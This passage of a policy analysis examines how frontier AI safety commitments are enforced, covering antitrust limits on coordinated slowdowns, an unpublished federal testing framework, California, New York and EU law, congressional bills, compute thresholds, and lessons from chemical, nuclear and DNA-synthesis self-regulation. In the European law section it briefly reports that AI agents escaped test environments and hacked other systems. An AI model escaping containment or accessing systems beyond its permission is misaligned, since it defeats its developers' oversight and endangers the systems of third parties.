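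The subscribers will probably need more evidence than the public statements. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. However, private messages between executives could strengthen the subscribers' case if it got far enough for them to obtain the messages.

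Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers had each overpaid by $2 a month for a year, the companies would owe $3.6 billion. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each breach of the developer's own safety framework. An American developer may therefore take a much larger legal risk by agreeing with competitors to slow down than by breaking a safety promise.

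Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. Both can be right, because companies can share testing methods or warn one another about an attack without agreeing to sell less. They would need the waiver mainly for agreements on speed, which were the main part of Amodei's proposal.

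Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect discussions that drifted from safety to prices, and Congress might find it hard to withdraw later. As guidance, the Justice Department could examine a specific plan and say in a letter whether it would challenge it. But the letter would not stop customers from suing, so developers with only this guidance could still face cases like the one the subscribers brought.

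The same uncertainty affects the Accord. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that the signatories' regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, attended the December meeting as a vice chair of the task force. His agency is therefore unlikely to object to the deadlines. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' approval does not make an illegal agreement lawful, so private plaintiffs could still challenge any limit on speed that came out of such meetings.

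A law that imposes the same limit on every developer avoids the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another. It would also bind companies that refused to cooperate, which is why Amodei, in his September essay, called regulation the most effective method of pacing.

### The unpublished federal testing framework

The federal government already reviews some models before release under an arrangement it calls voluntary. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to create a framework in which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. According to PPC Land, Trump delayed signing that version after objections from the industry and Sacks.

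Companies had reason to take part. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is, in practice, a licensing system. A developer might keep a voluntary promise to the government for a long time if it believes the government could otherwise take its product off the market.

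OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the framework at the White House on 4 August, but the administration did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the June order allows officials to classify the tests that determine which models it covers, and gives the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Someone familiar with the August briefing told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended, and that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

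Smaller developers and those that release open-weight models fear that the framework will strengthen the leaders. Open-weight models appear to be outside it. That spares their developers a delay of up to a month, but customers may prefer closed models that the government has examined. These developers also don't know whether they could choose to submit a model. Companies that attended the briefing can plan their next release around rules that the others have to guess.

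The government has some reason to keep its tests secret, because attackers could learn from a published list which capabilities it considers most dangerous. But officials could describe who is covered, how long a review takes and how to appeal without revealing the tests. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). In early November, The Information reported, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not check whether a company had complied.

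### State laws

A public promise can have legal force even without a special law. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers about safety, and investors can sue over false statements. But a company can usually avoid such cases by announcing that it has changed its policy. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by making a company's own safety framework enforceable.

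The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

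All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

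New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated lower ones.

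These sums are tiny for the leading developers. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. If a developer has a 50% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine deters only breaches that would gain it less than $500,000. The laws probably work mostly in other ways. If a court found that a company had lied about a catastrophic risk, the finding would damage its reputation with customers and provide evidence for investors' lawsuits. Protected employees are also more likely to report a breach.

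States are also beginning to regulate audits. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California passed laws in October 2026 to validate AI auditors. If these rules set real standards for auditor independence, they could make the Accord's audits more informative, though a company might still hire a different auditor for its voluntary audit.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on AI developers regardless of their own policies. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual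 revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 equalled its revenue in the third, 3% of its revenue for the year would be about $1.5 billion.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework, define levels of risk and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Meta therefore still has to satisfy the Commission by some other means, as would a company that withdrew from the code.

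The Commission's first big cases may test how far these duties reach. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the Act constrains developers less during the stage when they first discover what a model can do.

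### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals for federal regulation. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
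| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would regulate releases, but a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. Only the SAFE AI Act would directly allow a common rule on speed. It has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would grow 11-fold in that time.

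None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Trump has rejected a slowdown and could veto a bill that imposed one. Companies also disagree about federal law. Amodei treats his five elements as a minimum and opposes a broad ban on state regulation, according to thezvi, while other companies might accept weak federal rules in exchange for such a ban.

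### What a company can still rewrite

Senate Bill 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets it decide most of the framework's contents. The law lists the subjects to cover, such as danger thresholds and the security of model weights, and the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. It can weaken them at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic's pause commitment had been part of a framework under this law, the company could still have dropped it in February 2026 with a published explanation.

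A company can also keep its most demanding promises out of the enforceable document. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Cautious lawyers have a reason to narrow any promise that can be enforced, so the law may discourage the promises that are hardest to keep.

| Duty | Can the company weaken it alone? |
|---|---|
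| Follow the Accord's controls and audits | Yes, at any time |
| Follow a published safety framework (California) | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| Report incidents, tell the truth about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers (California) | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours (New York) | No |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk (EU) | Partly, because it proposes the method but the Commission can reject it |
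| Obtain approval before release (proposed MONITOR Act) | No |

Most of the duties that a company cannot weaken require it to disclose information. The public would learn more about a dangerous model, but the company could still train it. European law comes closest to an enforceable limit because the Commission can restrict the sale of a model if its developer has not reduced the risks enough, although the developer first judges what level of risk is acceptable.

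Companies find it harder to rewrite their safety commitments when they have to explain the changes. Anthropic's changes drew criticism because it published every version of its policy, and California now requires the same openness from competitors that disclosed less. Employees, investors and legislators would at least know if a company could not give a good reason for a change.

### Do the thresholds keep pace?

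A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covered almost no models when California's legislature first debated it. If Epoch AI's median projection is right, the same threshold will cover more than 200 models by 2030, though many of them will be far behind the frontier.

The revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties. This spares start-ups the fixed costs of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. At the price Google pays SpaceX, Reflection AI's $150 million a month would rent about 46,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train a 10^26 FLOP model in nine weeks. Reflection could train such a model without publishing a safety framework, as long as its revenue stayed below $500 million.

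A more serious gap is that efficient models may never reach the compute threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 falls below both the American and European thresholds, although it slightly outscores Grok 4, which is well above both. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, as it did for image recognition, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in 30 months. Developers could then build a model with that capability without triggering the American laws.

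The EU can respond faster than the states because the Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model is as capable as those above it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Anthropic has proposed that federal thresholds be reviewed at least once a year and eventually depend on capabilities instead of compute, according to The Decoder. A capability threshold would cover capable models trained with less compute, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model, and it could be tempted to test less thoroughly.

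Legislators could also define the threshold relative to the largest training run, for example as a tenth of its compute. Since 2010, about three models a year have met that definition, so the rule would apply only to the leaders. It would suit a speed limit, which is meant to slow competition among the leaders, but it would be a poor way to control biological or cyber weapons, because a model that can help to build one remains just as dangerous after larger models have been trained.

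## Self-regulation in other industries

The White House Accord relies on competitors to monitor their own safety, with auditors they choose and no penalties. Older industries have tried similar arrangements long enough for researchers to measure some of the results. American chemical companies adopted a shared code but had little power to enforce it. Nuclear power operators inspected one another, backed by an insurer and a regulator. Suppliers of synthetic DNA agreed to check customers' orders for dangerous sequences just as DNA was getting much cheaper to make.

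### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public turned against chemical companies in general. Five years later the industry's US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Its codes list more than 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and preventing pollution, but set no limits on emissions. Companies chose their own targets and reported their own progress.

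Chemical firms had good reason to worry about one another's accidents. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an accident at one firm cut the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average loss was about 1.1%. The firm that had the accident lost about 1.4%, averaged over the whole period. With losses of 1.1% and 1.4%, in an industry of 20 firms of equal value, the other 19 would together lose about 15 times as much as the firm responsible.

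King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which plants report their emissions of listed chemicals, for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. For each plant they added up

pounds of each chemical released ÷ the size of spill that requires emergency action.

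That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. King and Lenox compared each plant's total with the amount they would expect from a plant of the same size and line of business in the same year. A firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

Members improved no faster than non-members. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The evidence that the programme failed to help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Members also tended to pollute more than similar firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that some joined for protection from public pressure, knowing that the association was unlikely to punish them.

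The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so the programme would have looked like a success without a comparison group. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports that members have cut their most serious process accidents by 24% since 2017, but it does not compare them with non-members.

The programme did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after it started, an average accident at one firm had a negligible effect on other firms' share prices. The change came from accidents at member firms, which now did less damage to other firms' share prices, perhaps because members had told the public more about their plants. A safety programme can therefore reduce the pressure on an industry without making it cleaner.

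The evidence on accidents is more favourable. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, or 69% of the total. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but it would make sense for self-regulation to reduce accidents more than pollution. An explosion is obvious to everyone and destroys the company's own equipment, whereas a company can release more of a chemical than necessary without losing any production.

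### What outside certification added

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Before that, it relied on members' own reports and optional peer review, and it had never expelled a company for breaking the code, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Under the new rule, members had to pass audits at their headquarters and a sample of plants, and renew the certificate every three years.

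Two studies found that the audits had no clear effect on emissions or accidents. The final version of the emissions study (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010. The accident study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), used data from 1,136 plants.

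One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not whether its emissions fell. The Accord's external audits could have the same weakness. Another likely reason is that there was less left to improve. By 2002, laws already required 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

Responsible Care had 130 member firms in the 1990 data and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants, so most of their competitors never adopted the code. Yet King and Lenox found no sign that cleaner firms were leaving or dirtier ones rushing to join. Bertrand, an official of the association, recently told Congress that it has more than 150 members. The programme has probably survived decades of competition partly because it demanded so little that companies could join without changing what they did.

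King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes need impartial checks on compliance and some outside threat, such as regulation. Nuclear power had both impartial checks and an outside threat.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman, quoted by Barnett and King, said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Another accident might have turned the public and the government against every nuclear plant in the country.

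The blogger Devanney also points to a financial tie. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at anyone's plant. But in 1979 the law capped each owner's share at $5 million per reactor for each accident. That was a small sum for a utility, so the threat to the whole industry's future was probably the stronger motive.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry. It reported that in 2010, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. About a third of each 20-person team were permanent inspectors. The rest came from other utilities, some on loan for up to two years and others for a single inspection. Each team spent two weeks at the site and several more preparing and reviewing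 its findings.

INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president revealed all the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s.

Poor grades also meant higher insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could see the ratings and charged less for well-run sites. No utility has left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

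The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut plants, backed both, and INPO told it about serious problems. In 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The NRC closed the plant in 1987. When the owner proposed a plan to restart it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. This was a much heavier penalty than any under Responsible Care, but it came more than two years after the first reports.

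Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and over 90% by the late 2000s. INPO's contribution to this improvement can't be measured, because every US operator belonged to it and the NRC was regulating them all at the same time. Reliable plants also earn more, so much of what INPO asked for was in the utilities' own interest, which makes its record weaker evidence that companies will keep a promise that reduces their sales.

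The system depended on secrecy, which made it easier for utilities to be frank with inspectors but left the public less informed. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had skipped about 12 public safety notices in two years because INPO had already warned the industry privately. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations of their plants but could not base regulatory action on them.

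### When nuclear operators began to compete

For its first two decades, INPO served mostly regional monopolies with regulated prices, so one utility could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers to it. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold dozens of reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman found no sign that these reactors became less safe. An owner selling at market prices loses all of a reactor's revenue when it shuts down, so it has a strong reason to avoid problems that could cause a shutdown.

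Mergers have since reduced INPO's membership to 22. Its inspection system worked well among companies with few secrets to keep from one another, but it may be harder to extend to new companies that compete over reactor designs, because their main asset is a secret design. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive said that INPO was drawing up non-disclosure agreements so that it could talk to some of these companies. INPO had had little contact with others, many of them developing very small reactors, and had not settled its role in a government programme for pilot reactors.

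### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them and deliver it by post. Most customers are ordinary researchers, but someone could order parts of a dangerous virus and assemble them.

In 2009 five of the largest suppliers of synthetic genes formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They agreed to compare every gene order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens, have an expert review any match, check who the customer was, and keep records for eight years. The consortium estimated that its members had about 80% of the world market.

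Competition nearly produced a weaker standard. *Nature* reported that year that a group of mostly German suppliers wanted human experts to examine suspicious orders, while two larger companies proposed a faster automatic check. Experts objected that it could miss threats. The two companies then helped to found the consortium, whose protocol included human review.

The suppliers outside the consortium matter most, even though its members hold 80% of the market, because an attacker can turn to them. If each supplier an attacker tries has a 20% chance of not screening, the attacker has a 67% chance of finding, within five attempts, at least one that doesn't screen (1 − 0.8^5). An attacker who already knows which suppliers don't screen needs only one attempt. Near-complete coverage is therefore much better than 80% coverage at preventing deliberate misuse. For accidents, however, careful conduct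 by 80% of an industry removes a large part of the risk even if the rest do nothing.

Cheaper synthesis also made screening harder to afford. The price of a gene fell from several dollars per base (one letter of the sequence) in the early 2000s to less than 10 cents by the late 2010s, but a person still had to review suspicious orders. If screening costs $10 per order, it adds 1% to the price of a 1,000-base gene at $1 a base, but 12.5% at 8 cents. A supplier outside the consortium can skip the check and charge less. Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman of the J. Craig Venter Institute warned about this pressure in *DNA Synthesis and Biosecurity* (2015).

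The consortium nonetheless grew to more than two dozen members by the early 2020s. But benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory, threatened its coverage in another way. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine, but each sequence goes unchecked unless the machine has built-in screening. Early models made only short pieces of DNA, which a skilled user would have to join together.

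Anyone can test a DNA supplier by placing an order, so outsiders can discover breaches more easily than in the chemical or nuclear industries. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Critics replied that it was legal to send such fragments to a genuine research organisation, but the test suggests that many suppliers, whether or not they had promised to screen, would have failed to detect a careful attacker.

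A supplier caught skipping the check risked its reputation and its place in the consortium, but for most of this period it faced no legal penalty. In 2024 the White House published rules under which federally funded researchers could buy only from suppliers that screened. A year later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules.

### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

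| | Responsible Care | INPO | Gene synthesis consortium | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 130 in 1990, out of about 1,500 | All US operators, 26 in 2010 | 5 in 2009, with about 80% of the market | 5 with the most computing power |
| Who could observe a breach | Mainly the company, though emissions data were public | Inspectors from rival firms, the insurer and the regulator | Anyone who placed a test order | Mainly the company and its staff |
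| Cost of a breach | Embarrassment; expulsion was possible but unused | Higher premiums, loss of insurance, dismissal or closure | Reputation and membership | Criticism, and fines under some laws |
| When competition grew | Membership stayed stable but members did no better than others | No sign of worse safety | Screening took up more of the price and outsiders could undercut members | Several developers weakened their pause commitments |

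INPO enforced its standards among 26 utilities, while five DNA suppliers could not stop customers from placing dangerous orders elsewhere. Having few members seems to matter less than whether outsiders can do the same harm and whether anyone can punish a breach. AI developers resemble the DNA suppliers in that outsiders can do the same harm, because companies outside an agreement can match the leaders' models within months.

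AI also changes much faster than any of these industries. INPO could inspect a plant every two years because reactors ran for decades and came in a few known designs. A developer that releases a major model every six months would release four between visits. INPO's inspectors knew from long experience what a well-run plant looked like, whereas nobody has yet run AI systems much more capable than people.

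Foreign rivals were less of a problem for nuclear utilities, because a customer in Ohio can't buy electricity from a reactor in China. That also made it easier for utilities to cooperate with operators abroad. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and INPO's staff now visit some Chinese plants several times a year. The association was developing a centre in Shanghai in early 2026. AI developers in the United States and China compete for the same customers and for military advantage, so they would give away much more by letting each other's inspectors in.

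An accident at one AI company could lead governments to restrict all of them, just as the Three Mile Island accident threatened to bring restrictions on all the nuclear utilities. But the company's customers might also move to its rivals, and a developer that expects to gain customers this way has less reason to help prevent accidents. AI developers also have no mutual insurer like the one the utilities have, so a reckless company does not automatically face higher premiums or lose its cover.

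The reward for moving first is also far larger in AI. No utility expected to take over the electricity industry by running its reactors less carefully, and regulated prices limited what utilities could gain by doing so. Some AI developers believe that the first company to automate AI research could gain a lasting lead. A higher insurance premium would do little to deter a company that believed this, and even the threat of a shutdown might not deter it if it expected to gain that lead before a regulator could act.
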